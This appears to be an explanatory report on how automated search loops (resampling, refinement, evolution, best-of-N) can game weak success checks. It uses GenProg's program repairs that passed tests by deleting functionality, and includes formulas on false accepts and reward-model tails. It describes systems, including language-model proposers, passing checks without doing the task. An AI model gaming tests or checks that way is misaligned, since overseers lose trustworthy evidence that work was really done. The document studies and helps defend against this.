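# Weak success checks in AI search systems, and the validators that make them harder to game

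## Search loops, success checks and test oracles

Many AI systems solve problems by trial and error. The system proposes a candidate, which may be a program, a change to a program or a written answer, and runs an automatic test on it. If the candidate fails, the system proposes another, often using information from the failure, and continues until one passes or the budget runs out. This procedure is a *generate-test-refine loop*, and the automatic test is the *success check*.

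A search loop is useful because developers can find a good candidate without knowing how to build one, as long as they can recognise it. But recognising one can also be hard, so developers often check something easier to measure, such as whether a program exits without an error code. A candidate can then pass the success check without doing the intended task, which is called *gaming*.

Software engineers met the problem early, in two fields this report often returns to. One is *automated program repair*, which starts from a program and evidence of a bug, usually a set of tests of which at least one fails, and tries to fix the program without a human programmer. Some repair tools derive a single fix by reasoning, but most of those surveyed in *Advances in Automated Program Repair and a Call to Arms* (Weimer, 2013) generate many candidate fixes and test each one.

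*Fuzzing* runs a program on very many generated inputs, often random ones, to see whether any cause a crash or another obvious failure. Security testers use it to find memory errors and similar weaknesses. It needs no list of correct answers because a rule such as "do not crash" holds for nearly every input, as Barr, Harman and colleagues explain in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*. The candidates in fuzzing are inputs, and the search succeeds when one of them makes the program fail.

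### The loop step by step

Suppose a programmer has a sorting routine that wrongly returns [1, 3, 2] when given the list [3, 1, 2]. The programmer gives it to an automatic repair system, along with a check that runs the routine on a few lists and passes it if every output is in order, meaning that no number comes before a smaller one.

The system proposes an edited version of the routine and runs it on the test lists. The check scores the outputs as pass or fail, or by counting the lists that came out in order. The system then keeps or discards the edited version and uses the score, an error message, or the surviving code to make its next proposal.

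A typical loop rejects most proposals. *Veritas* (2026) describes a system that writes verifiers for tasks given to AI agents, and its developers used such a loop to improve the system. In each round, a model or a researcher proposed one edit to the system's scaffold, the software around the model. A mechanical filter rejected edits that named a particular task or benchmark. An edit survived only if the verifiers then agreed better with the official verdicts on a separate set of validation tasks. Four of the 32 proposed edits survived.

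Search loops differ mainly in what they feed back to the model, and the simplest feed back nothing. In *resampling*, often called best-of-N, the system repeatedly asks a language model for a new sorting routine and returns one that passes the check, or the one that scores best. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, worked roughly this way. It generated a large pool of programs, then filtered and clustered them. *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) classes this approach as explicit generate-and-test search.

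*Refinement* works on one candidate and sends the result of each test back to the model. For the sorting routine, the message might be "output out of order at position 2". The model may correct the faulty comparison, or it may add a line that drops any number smaller than the last one kept, so that [3, 1, 2] becomes [3], which is in order. The survey *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025) reports that refinement helps most in the first one to three rounds. After that, improvement levels off or reverses because the feedback is noisy or misleading.

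*Evolution* keeps a population of candidates and creates new ones from those with high scores. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) describes the usual cycle. The system picks a parent program by score, builds a prompt from its code and the problem description, gets an edit from the model, runs and scores the result, and stores it for later parent selection. It repeats this hundreds or thousands of times. In the paper's experiments, the parent came from the top fifth of the population 70% of the time and from the rest otherwise, so that some weaker programs were still used in case they led to better ones.

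*Is Evolution Worth Its Tokens?* (Xu, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared resampling, evolutionary search and refinement on 40 optimisation problems from programming contests. Each search had a budget of 600,000 tokens (the word fragments that language models process) per problem, which cost about four dollars. It received results on five public test cases, and the program it submitted was then scored on hidden cases. Resampling tested 96 programs per problem and averaged 1,426 points. The evolutionary search, the paper's port of ShinkaEvolve, averaged 1,402 points. It tested only 27 programs per problem, partly because each prompt had to include old programs from the archive. Refinement that started afresh every few turns tested 54 programs per problem and averaged 1,560 points.

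The content of the feedback also mattered, at least from one turn to the next. When the feedback included error messages and a result for each test case, the model fully repaired a partly failing program on its next turn 52% of the time, compared with 36% without them, though the final scores did not clearly differ. These results come from one model at one budget, so they cannot settle which form of search is best in general. All three forms rely on the success check to determine which candidates are kept.

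### Task, proxy and check

In the sorting example, the intended task is to return the same numbers in increasing order. The *proxy* is the property the programmer chose to measure instead, which is that the output is in order. It is a *weak* proxy because the output can be in order even if the routine doesn't sort correctly. The check is the code that measures the proxy, and that code can have its own faults.

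Weimer gave an example of a faulty check from work on GenProg, an early program-repair system that evolves patches by random change and selection. The software that ran the test suite for the programming language PHP and the wrapper that connected it to GenProg encoded a program's exit status differently. As a result, a program that crashed every time counted as passing, even though the tests themselves may have been reasonable.

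Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, put the gap between task and proxy into symbols. Their subject is the training of models, but the notation fits search just as well. For an input *x* and an output *y*, let *r*\*(*x*, *y*) be the true value of the output and *r̃*(*x*, *y*) the value that the proxy assigns to it. The proxy gap is

Δ(*x*, *y*) = *r*\*(*x*, *y*) − *r̃*(*x*, *y*).

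When *x* = [3, 1, 2] and each output is scored 1 for success and 0 for failure, the output [1, 2, 3] gets 1 from the proxy and has a true value of 1, so the gap is 0. The empty list [] also gets 1 from the proxy, because it has no elements out of order, but its true value is 0, so the gap is −1. The outputs [2], [1, 3] and [7, 7, 7] get the same scores as the empty list. Wang and colleagues describe such a proxy as a compression that gives many different behaviours one score. The check cannot distinguish the right answer from the others in that group, so the loop returns whichever one the proposer reaches first.

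A check can pass a wrong candidate, such as the routine that returns an empty list (a *false accept*), or fail a correct one (a *false reject*). The order check never produces a false reject, since every correctly sorted list is in order, but other checks do. Suppose a routine sorts people by surname, and a check compares its output with one stored answer. If two people share a surname, either may come first, but the check rejects every routine that puts them in the opposite order from the stored answer.

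False rejects waste effort and, in a bad case, leave the loop with nothing to return. The harm from false accepts depends on the type of loop. In resampling, the wrong candidate becomes the answer. In refinement, it also ends the work early. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* (2026) stresses this danger, based on a study in which models edited code for drawings and an imperfect visual checker judged the results. The paper also recommends measuring the accuracy of a checker's verdicts separately from the quality of its feedback, because a checker can be good at one and bad at the other. In evolution, the wrong candidate becomes a parent. Ishibashi and colleagues warn that if its score is inflated enough, its descendants can take over the population and make the rest of the search nearly worthless. The number of candidates also matters, because in a long search most of the accepted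 candidates can be wrong even if the check has a low error rate on single candidates.

### A sorting program that returned nothing

The toy example resembles a well-known story in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of 32 anecdotes from researchers who had worked with evolutionary algorithms. MIT Lincoln Labs tried GenProg on a buggy sorting program, with tests that checked whether the output was in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed the tests.

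The story is documented only as testimony. Lehman and colleagues cite Weimer's 2013 keynote address as their source. The published version of that address is a three-page abstract, mostly references, in which Weimer promises, "time permitting", a frank discussion of mistakes made with GenProg. It does not mention sorting. The slides of the talk do include the story, in four short lines that state who ran the test, what the tests measured, what GenProg did ("always output the empty set"), and that more tests gave a better repair. Neither account includes the program, the tests, the patch or a log.

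Weimer helped create GenProg and co-authored the 2018 collection, so the two accounts are not independent, and both describe an evaluation at another institution. There is little reason to doubt that it happened, because GenProg's better-documented results include similar failures and the mechanism is simple enough to check by hand. But these sources don't provide enough to rerun the experiment, and the story doesn't show how often such failures occur.

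The GenProg sorting case shows that gaming requires no intent. GenProg changed code at random and gave more offspring to versions that passed more tests. It had no model of what the programmer wanted and no plan to get around it. Lehman and colleagues note that evolution lacks foresight and intent, and that exploiting a loophole in a measure is often simpler than achieving the result the measure stands for. In the sorting case, a single deletion may be enough to empty the output, while a real repair needs a particular change in a particular place. Random edits will tend to hit the deletion first, and selection then favors it because it passes the tests. A language model that proposes candidates may represent the check and reason about how to satisfy it, which can make gaming more frequent or more elaborate, but the loop would produce some gaming even without such a model.

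### The test oracle problem

The obvious remedy is a better check, but designing one for the repair system raises a much older problem. Software testers use the word *oracle* for whatever decides whether an observed behaviour is right or wrong. The term dates from a 1978 paper by William Howden. The *test oracle problem* is how to tell correct behaviour from incorrect behaviour for a given input. Barr and colleagues point out that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs automatically, but had paid much less attention to automating verdicts on the outputs.

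Barr and colleagues formally define an oracle *D* as a function that takes a record of inputs and responses and returns true or false, though it may have no answer for some records. They compare it with the ground truth *G*, an imaginary oracle that always gives the right answer. An oracle is *sound* if *D*(*a*) implies *G*(*a*) for any record *a*, meaning it makes no false accepts. It is *complete* if *G*(*a*) implies *D*(*a*), meaning it makes no false rejects. By these definitions, the order check is complete but not sound, while a check that rejects everything is sound but useless. Barr and colleagues write that, in general, no oracle can be both sound and complete.

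They classify oracles by the source of the verdict. Of the 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 that they gathered, 317 concern *specified* oracles, which judge behaviour against a formal statement of what the program should do. For sorting, such a statement is short. *Certification of Bilateral Patience Sort in Theorema and Rocq* (2026) defines a sorting algorithm as a function whose output, for every input list, is in order and is a permutation of the input. Both conditions are necessary. A routine that always returns the empty list would pass a check for order alone, and one that returns its input unchanged would pass a check for permutation alone. The permutation check must also account for repeated numbers. If it only confirms that every number in one list occurs somewhere in the other, [1, 2] passes as a sorted version of [2, 1, 2].

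Real specifications contain mistakes like this. *Spotting Specification Gaps with Small Proof-Oriented Tests* (2026) describes how to look for them by taking a tiny case and trying to prove that the specification allows only the right answer. For sorting, the test is to prove that the only sorted permutation of [3, 2, 1] is [1, 2, 3]. A first round of such tests on AutoCLRS, a set of formally specified textbook algorithms, found notable gaps in eight of them. For example, the specification for inserting an item into a hash table did not guarantee that the insertion succeeded.

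Most software has no formal specification, or has one that is out of date. Testers then use *derived* oracles, which base their verdicts on another source: an earlier version of the program, its documentation, a second implementation, or a relation that should hold between several runs (a metamorphic relation). To check the sorting routine, the programmer could run the standard library's sort on the same lists and compare results, which would catch the empty list at once. But a flawed source can produce a wrong verdict, and an earlier version of the program may contain the same bug. Some tools infer rules from a program's past behaviour, and people are not reliable at spotting the incorrect ones. In one experiment that Barr and colleagues cite, participants misclassified half of the incorrect rules that a tool called Daikon had inferred from Java programs.

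An *implicit* oracle needs no knowledge of the particular program. It looks for behaviour that is wrong in nearly any program, such as a crash, a deadlock or a memory leak. Fuzzing depends heavily on these oracles, and sanitizers help them catch more faults by stopping a program when it commits a defined error. Implicit oracles take little effort to use and work almost everywhere, but they reveal little about whether a program does what it is meant to do. For example, a sorting routine that always returns an empty list is fast and passes these checks, because it does not crash or leak memory.

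When none of these is available, a *human* has to check the output. Research in this area mostly tries to save that person's time, with fewer and shorter tests or with inputs that are easier to read. Anyone can see that [1, 3] is not a sorted version of [3, 1, 2], but a list of a million numbers is hard to check by eye. Some programs are hard for any judge because they are meant to find an answer that nobody has yet. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker called these "non-testable". Even when a skilled tester uses them, oracles are what *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* calls heuristic devices, which help with a decision but sometimes point to the wrong one.

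A *judge*, meaning a language model that scores another system's output, does not fit neatly into this scheme because it does the human's job but runs automatically inside the loop. Its verdict on the same output may also change from one run to the next, whereas a *deterministic* oracle always gives the same verdict. Barr and colleagues allow for probabilistic oracles. If such an oracle is right clearly more than half the time on a given case, a tester can run it on that case many times and become as confident as desired in the result. But if a judge usually accepts a particular wrong answer, repeating the check only makes the error look more certain.

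## How search magnifies small errors in a check

A check that classifies 95% of candidates correctly can still accept mostly wrong ones. The share of accepted candidates that are correct depends on both the check's error rates and how often the system proposes correct candidates.

### Why the same check is less reliable on harder tasks

Let *p* be the share of proposed candidates that are correct, *s* the chance that a correct one passes the check, and *f* the chance that a wrong one passes. A share *ps* of all proposals is correct and passes, while a share (1 − *p*)*f* is wrong and passes. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is therefore

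*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

A check with *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05 passes 95% of correct proposals and 5% of wrong ones. Suppose one proposal in five is correct. Out of 1,000 proposals, 190 of the 200 correct ones and 40 of the 800 wrong ones pass on average, so about 83% of the accepted proposals are correct. On a harder task, where only one proposal in a hundred is correct, an average of 9.5 correct proposals and 49.5 wrong ones pass, so only about 16% of the accepted proposals are correct.

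The formula is simpler in terms of odds. The odds that an accepted candidate is correct equal the odds before the check, *p*/(1 − *p*), times *s*/*f*. That ratio is 19 here, so odds of 1 to 4 become 19 to 4, and odds of 1 to 99 become 19 to 99. The developers would have to cut *f* from 5% to about 0.2% to make accepted answers to the harder task as reliable as those to the easier one.

Some checks barely change the odds that work is correct. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend software over several stages, the agents wrote their own tests. Work that passed those tests at the end of a stage also passed the benchmark's hidden tests 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.4% over all stages, which gives an *s*/*f* of about 1.1. When the previous stage had failed, only 24.5% of the work that passed the agents' tests also passed the hidden ones. The formula predicts a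 drop like this if correct work is rarer after a failure, but the agents' tests may also have repeated the mistakes in their code, which would raise *f*.

### Retrying until something passes

Suppose a system makes one attempt at each of 1,000 easier tasks and 1,000 harder ones. It accepts 230 answers to the easier tasks and 59 to the harder ones, and 69% of these 289 answers are correct. If it instead retries every task until an answer passes, it accepts 2,000 answers. Half of them come from the harder tasks, and the share of accepted answers that are correct falls to 49%.

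Retrying raises the number of correct answers from about 200 to 987, but it also raises the number of accepted wrong answers from about 90 to 1,013. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a correct one does good, the system does better by making one attempt per task and giving up if that attempt fails the check.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, modeled when to stop generating new attempts. In their model, each rejection is evidence that the task is hard. They used values measured for the language model Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks. 58% of the tasks are easy, and the check passes every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. Llama writes a correct program 87% of the time on easy tasks and 13% of the time on hard ones. By their formula, one rejection lowers the probability that the task is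 easy from 58% to 17%, and a second lowers it to 3%. On a hard task, the next attempt has a 13% chance of producing a correct program and a 22% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. With the penalties they tried for a wrong answer, the best number of attempts was three or fewer, even with no penalty for the computation used.

The experiments used HumanEval and a similar set called MBPP. The original tests served as the check, and much larger test suites then determined which accepted programs were correct. One accepted program, by Code Llama 7B, sorted a list of number words but dropped the repeats. Weaker models' accepted programs were wrong more often. For many of these models, accepted programs were correct less often than a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries could match GPT-4o's accuracy. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct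 one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models in that comparison.

These were small tasks and older models, and most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. For some models, the share of wrong answers grew slowly with more attempts, so longer searches were worthwhile when errors did little harm. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain why these models differed from the others.

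Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, later derived the exact chance that a system returns a correct answer when it can make up to *N* attempts. If *q* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f* is the chance that a single attempt passes, the result is

(*ps*/*q*) × (1 − (1 − *q*)ᴺ).

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows, so the first factor, the share derived above, sets a ceiling. On the harder task, 300 attempts would include at least one correct candidate 95% of the time, but the system would return a correct answer only 16% of the time. Iyengar tested the formula on programming-contest problems with real tests, using 8 to 64 sample programs per problem to forecast success with up to 8,192. The average error was 2.1 percentage points, compared with 2.8 for a standard curve fitted to the same samples.

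Iyengar also found that wrong programs from stronger models pass fixed tests more often. On HumanEval, *f* ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. This is compatible with the findings of Stroebl and colleagues, who measured the share of accepted programs that are wrong, which also depends on *p*. Suppose a strong model is right 90% of the time with an *f* of 31%, and a weak one is right 10% of the time with an *f* of 1.5%. If every correct program passes, 3% of the strong model's accepted programs are wrong, compared with 12% of the weak model's. Because *f* varies between models, developers have to measure it again whenever they change the model.

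### How feedback raises the false-accept rate

In resampling, the model draws every candidate for a task from the same distribution, so *f* stays the same however long the search lasts. The search can return only what the model could have produced in a single draw. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that the chance of resampling finding a rare exploit depends on how often the model produces it and on the number of draws.

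Refinement removes this protection because each message from the check changes what the model proposes next. In the sorting example, the same error message could prompt a real fix or a line that deletes the offending number. Both edits make the candidate more likely to pass, so *p* and *f* can rise together. Suppose feedback raises *p* from 0.2 to 0.4 and *f* from 0.05 to 0.3. The system now proposes twice as many correct candidates, but the share of accepted candidates that are correct falls from 83% to 68%. If *s* stays the same, refinement makes accepted answers more reliable only when the odds of a correct proposal grow by a larger factor than *f*.

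Statisticians face a similar problem when they keep adjusting a method and testing it on the same data. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) bounds the resulting error by counting the possible feedback messages. To apply the argument to program search, suppose that the tests are drawn at random, and that a wrong program has at most a 1% chance of passing them if the model wrote it without any information about them. If the model writes two such programs, the chance that a wrong one passes is at most 2%. Now suppose that, before the model writes the second program, the system reports which of five tests the first one failed. The report can take 32 forms, so the second program is one of up to 32 possibilities, and the bound on its chance of passing wrongly rises to 32%. In general, *k* bits of feedback can multiply the bound by 2ᵏ.

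This is a worst case, since a model may make little use of the information or use it to fix the real fault. But revealing less lowers the bound. If the system reports only "failed" and stops at the first pass, every message before the end is the same, and the bound grows only in proportion to the number of attempts. Dwork and colleagues designed a similar procedure for reusing test data. It normally just confirms that a result holds up, and it gives a deliberately imprecise number when the result does not. Revealing less has a drawback in program search, because Xu and colleagues found that models repair more programs when they can see the error messages.

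Experiments in which models revise their code have had mixed results. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation*, Liang, Gan and colleagues (2026) let models revise programs up to twice after seeing failed security and functional tests, then judged the results with hidden tests. Structured feedback repaired 80 programs that had failed the hidden tests and broke none that had passed. However, the check could give feedback only on faults it detected. On 11 tasks from one benchmark, only 21 of 110 runs received any feedback, and four of those ended in a repair. In *Is the Cure Still Worse Than the Disease?*, which studied repairs to larger software projects, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) found that refinement raised the share of wrong patches among those that passed the visible tests from 21.8% to 25.5%.

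With a poor enough verifier, refining an answer can be worse than keeping the first one. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models answered questions about medical images and revised their answers over five rounds of feedback from a verifier. Average accuracy fell from 41.2% to 38.6%. By the end, the verifier had accepted a wrong answer in 88% of the runs that began with one. *Imperfect Visual Verification for Code Edition* reports that the same verifier can help one model and hinder another, so it recommends testing a verifier inside the loop where developers plan to use it.

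### Choosing the candidate with the highest score

Many searches rank candidates by a numerical score and keep the best one, which makes rare scoring errors matter much more. Suppose each candidate has an independent 1% chance of triggering a bug that inflates its score. Among 300 candidates, the chance that at least one triggers it is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If the inflated score is higher than any correct candidate could reach, the search will choose a candidate that triggered the bug whenever there is one. In circle packing, for instance, where a program tries to fit large circles into a square, a scorer that doesn't check for overlaps would give a high score to a program that piles the circles on top of each other.

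Most scoring errors are less dramatic, and a simple model covers them too:

observed score = true value + error.

A candidate can score high because its true value is high, because the error is large, or through some of both. Which is more likely depends on the *tail* of the error distribution, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Very large errors are extremely rare in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal bell curve, but in a heavy-tailed one their probability shrinks more slowly than any exponential.

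Suppose true values follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A candidate's score of 6 could combine a true value of 3 with an error of 3, or a true value of 0 with an error of 6. If the errors follow the same normal distribution, the first combination is about 8,000 times as likely as the second. If they follow a Cauchy distribution, whose density falls only with the square of the error when errors are large, the second is about 24 times as likely as the first. With Cauchy errors, a very high score therefore mostly indicates a very large error.

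*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves general versions of both results for errors that are independent of the true value. It examines how the expected true value of candidates that score above a threshold changes as the threshold rises. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value, this expected value approaches the average for all candidates, so the benefit of selection shrinks to nothing. If the error has a sufficiently light tail and the true value has no upper limit, the expected value grows without limit. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

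True values often do have a limit, since an answer can't be better than correct. For that case, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as the number of candidates grows:

| Error, if independent of true value | Expected true value of the top-scoring candidate |
|---|---|
| Normal | Keeps improving towards the maximum |
| Laplace (exponential tail) | Levels off between the average and the maximum |
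| Heavy-tailed | Eventually returns to the average |

Kwa and colleagues write that the independence assumption seems not to hold in practice. Gui and colleagues show that if bad candidates have more erratic scores than good ones, selecting by score can do worse than choosing at random, even when the errors are normally distributed.

Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat the choice as a contest between the best-scoring correct answer and the best-scoring wrong one. Suppose that the scores of correct answers have mean μ_c and standard deviation σ_c, those of wrong answers have μ_w and σ_w, and both are normal. If correct answers score higher on average but wrong answers vary more, accuracy first rises with the number of candidates and then falls. The best wrong answer catches up at roughly

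*n*\* = exp[(μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²)].

The turning point is very sensitive to the difference between the standard deviations. When the means differ by 1, it comes at about 7 candidates if the standard deviations differ by 0.5, and at about 3,000 if they differ by 0.25.

Evidence from real scoring models is mixed. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models (models trained to score answers as people would) and found mostly light tails. Yano and colleagues tested six newer ones and found that wrong answers often had more variable scores, and that accuracy sometimes fell as the number of candidates grew. Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model, with 32 candidates per question. In six combinations, all on coding tasks, candidates in the top eighth of scores were correct less often than average. With one reward model, accuracy peaked at two candidates and was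 5.9 percentage points lower at 32.

This failure seems uncommon in small searches, but it could still be common in large ones. A choice among *N* candidates depends mainly on the top 1/*N* of the score distribution. A fault confined to the top 0.1% of scores would rarely show up in a test with 32 candidates, but could often decide the result of a search with several thousand.

### When a second check helps

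One response is to add a second check and require candidates to pass both. Suppose each check has *s* = 0.95 and *f* = 0.05, and the two err independently. A wrong candidate then passes both with probability 0.05 × 0.05, or 0.25%, while a correct candidate passes both about 90% of the time. On the harder task, where one proposal in a hundred is correct, the share of accepted candidates that are correct rises from 16% to 78%.

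That gain depends on the two checks being independent, because the second helps only by rejecting wrong candidates that passed the first. If it rejects only half of those, the share rises to just 27%. If the two checks always give the same verdict, the second adds nothing.

Language-model judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on more than 11,000 wrong answers to mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted about half of them. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have passed at least six of the eight, but a third did. Taking the majority of nine judge calls instead of a single verdict left final accuracy almost unchanged. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and raised accuracy by up to 4.8 percentage points. Developers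 therefore need to measure how much the errors overlap on their own task.

A second check is more likely to catch errors the first one missed if it measures something different. *SWE-Gate* (2026) tested whether software repairs fixed the reported problem and, separately, whether they met other constraints on the code. Across four models, 644 repairs passed the first set of tests, and 221 of those failed the second.

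False rejects accumulate as developers add checks. If ten checks each pass 95% of correct candidates independently, only about 60% of correct candidates pass them all. A long search can make up for this by generating more candidates, unless the checks reject every correct solution to a task, but a short search has few or no others to fall back on. In Iyengar's analysis of an agent that repairs software, filtering the agent's single attempt through a language-model verifier lowered the success rate from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the verifier rejected some correct repairs and the system had no others to use.

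A filter can also become ineffective if the system then ranks the candidates that pass by a faulty score. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) illustrates this with a simulation in which a safety filter wrongly passes a rare class of unsafe candidates whose scores have unusually large errors. With one candidate, 2.3% of the selections that passed the filter were unsafe. With 8,192 candidates, the share rose to 99.96% when the system selected by score, but did not increase when it chose at random among the candidates that passed.

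## Program repair that passes its tests by deleting functionality

*A Systematic Study of Automated Program Repair* (Le Goues, Dewey-Vogt and colleagues, 2012) reported that GenProg had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in real programs for about eight dollars each. Later papers repeated the figure and called GenProg state of the art. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the patches and found correct ones for only two of the 105 bugs. Many of the other patches had passed a check that did not look at the program's output, and most of the rest had removed the code that a test showed to be broken.

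### How GenProg searches

GenProg repairs C programs using a set of tests. The passing tests represent behaviour to keep, and the failing ones expose the bug. GenProg records which statements run during each test and edits only those that run during a failing test. An edit can delete a statement or copy one in from elsewhere in the same program. GenProg never writes new code, on the assumption that a programmer who got some logic wrong in one place probably got it right in another.

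GenProg uses an evolutionary search. A program's *fitness* is a weighted count of the tests it passes, and GenProg recombines and edits the fitter programs to make the next generation. Because the search is random, users usually run it several times with different seeds, which are starting values for the random choices.

Fitness guides the search best when it rises gradually as a program gets closer to a repair. But if the unpatched program already passes 99 of its 100 tests, it scores 99 and a full repair scores 100, with no score in between. A program that is one edit away from the repair then scores no better than one with a harmless, irrelevant edit. Until the search happens to find a full repair, fitness can only steer it away from edits that break other tests.

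Most of the 105 defects had only one failing test, and Qi and colleagues argue that GenProg's search can easily become random in such cases. Results from RSRepair, which makes the same kinds of edit but chooses them at random, support their view. Its developers reported that it found patches faster and in fewer trials than GenProg. A third system, AE, works through the possible edits in a fixed order and tries to skip any that are equivalent to one it has already tested.

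### Patches that failed their own tests

Qi and colleagues applied the published patches, recompiled the programs, ran them on the inputs from the original test suites and checked the outputs. They called a patch *plausible* if every output was correct. Only 110 of GenProg's 414 patches were plausible. For 37 of the 55 defects that GenProg had supposedly fixed, no patch gave correct outputs for all the inputs used to accept it.

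They traced the errors to *weak proxies*, their term for acceptance tests that check something weaker than correct output. The clearest case was libtiff, a library for handling image files. Of its 78 test scripts, 73 checked only that the program ended with exit code 0, which conventionally signals success, so a program could write a garbled image and still pass. Of the 155 libtiff patches that GenProg accepted, 137 gave a wrong output on at least one test input.

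The PHP tests let crashing programs pass, as Weimer had described, because GenProg's software read only the upper eight bits of the exit status, which are also zero after an illegal memory access. A patch could also change the behaviour of the script that tested it, for example by making the script end early with exit code 0, because the script was written in PHP and GenProg's software ran it with the patched version. GenProg had reported repairs for 28 PHP defects, but only five of them had a plausible patch.

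Qi and colleagues then checked whether each of the 414 plausible patches was correct, and found that only five were. For each patch they judged wrong, they wrote a test that exposed the fault and confirmed that the official corrected version of the program passed it. Two of the researchers, Fan Long and Martin Rinard, had built competing repair systems, so it matters that the tests are published and anyone who doubts a verdict can run the test behind it.

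The benchmark also included 36 defects, out of 105, where the developers had deliberately changed what the program did, so there was no bug to fix. GenProg's project page, squaresLab's *Evolutionary Program Repair*, still lists 55 repairs, although the group asks researchers, in its list of publications, to use a newer dataset for future experiments.

### Deleting the feature under test

Of GenProg's 110 plausible patches, 104 had the same effect as deleting functionality with a single change, either removing one statement or block or inserting one return or exit statement so later code never ran. This was often hard to see because the edits could look complicated.

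Deletions could pass because the tests barely covered some features. Often, one test exposed a bug in a feature and no other test used that feature, so a patch could disable it without failing any tests. For example, libtiff had a faulty check for integer overflow, which happens when a number is too large for the space that stores it. One test triggered the check by mistake, but no test checked that it caught real overflows. The patches removed the check, which brought back a known security vulnerability that let a remote attacker run code. Other patches left programs unable to do ordinary tasks, such as decompressing files or storing integers in an array. Some avoided memory errors by never freeing memory, so the program slowly used more of it.

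Human developers had worked with the same test suites, apparently without causing this kind of damage. Qi and colleagues explain that developers understand the wider program and want their patches to be correct, so a few tests may be enough to catch their mistakes. A repair system guided only by the tests needs a suite that rules out far more incorrect patches.

Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair system that only removes functionality, to see how much of the reported success could be explained by deletion. Kali can delete a statement or block, insert a return statement, or force a condition to be always true or always false. It ranks statements by how likely they are to be related to the defect, then tries its edits on the top 500 in a fixed order. It never had more than 1,700 candidate edits to test for any one defect, whereas the other systems seem to have had tens of thousands. The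 table compares the systems, and every column except the last counts defects.

| System | Reported fixed | With a plausible patch | With a correct patch | Plausible patches equivalent to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 | 18 | 2 | 104 of 110 |
| RSRepair | 24 | 10 | 2 | 37 of 44 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 of 27 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 | Removes functionality by design |

RSRepair's developers had tried it on only 24 of the defects, so its results are not directly comparable with the others. Kali also used corrected test scripts, while the other systems had searched with the faulty ones. Even so, Kali, which could not add new logic, matched or beat three systems that could copy existing code. A plausible patch on this benchmark was therefore very weak evidence that a system could repair programs.

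Kali's three correct patches also show that removing code is sometimes the right fix. In two of the three cases, the human developers had fixed the bug by deleting the same `if` statement. Qi and colleagues do not recommend Kali as a repair tool, but they found that even its wrong patches often pointed to the lines a developer needed to change. A programmer who knows that a patch is only a deletion can use it as a clue to the cause of the bug.

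### What happened when the check improved

Weak tests may have caused GenProg's failures, so Qi and colleagues checked whether better tests would lead it to better patches. They corrected the PHP software, rewrote the 73 libtiff scripts to compare image contents or properties with the correct output, and added tests that exposed every plausible but wrong GenProg patch. Then they reran GenProg with each combination of defect and random seed that had previously produced a wrong patch.

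The rerun produced 13 new patches for two defects, and all 13 were wrong. The researchers added two more tests to expose these patches and ran GenProg again, and it produced no patches.

The new tests were certain to reject the old patches, because the researchers wrote them to do so. More importantly, GenProg found no correct patches to replace them. In the earlier formula, better tests lower *f*, the chance that a wrong candidate passes, but they don't raise *p*, the share of candidates that are correct, which was apparently close to zero for these defects. The better tests removed false successes, which helps anyone who might have used the patches, but they didn't make GenProg better at repair.

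Qi and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that GenProg's *search space*, the set of all patches it could produce, may not contain a correct patch for most of these defects. The search space of SPR, a system that can make more kinds of edit, contains correct patches for 20 of the 105 defects, but only three of those patches are also in GenProg's. A study of more than 7,000 changes that people made to six open-source programs also supports this explanation. It found that only 3% to 17% of the changes could be assembled entirely from existing lines of code.

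The second explanation is that the search algorithm may be too inefficient to find the correct patches that exist. When only one test fails, GenProg has no partial scores to guide its search, and a correct patch may be one of tens of thousands of candidates.

Both explanations could be true, but the evidence for the first is more direct. GenProg had already fixed two defects correctly, and if SPR's 20 patches are a fair guide, even a perfect search of GenProg's space would have found very few more correct patches. The search method still matters once a space contains enough correct patches. Prophet learned from past human patches which kinds of change tend to be correct, ranked its candidates accordingly, and produced correct patches for 14 of the 105 defects. Unlike the extra tests, SPR's wider range of edits and Prophet's ranking changed what the repair system proposed.

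### Tests that the search never sees

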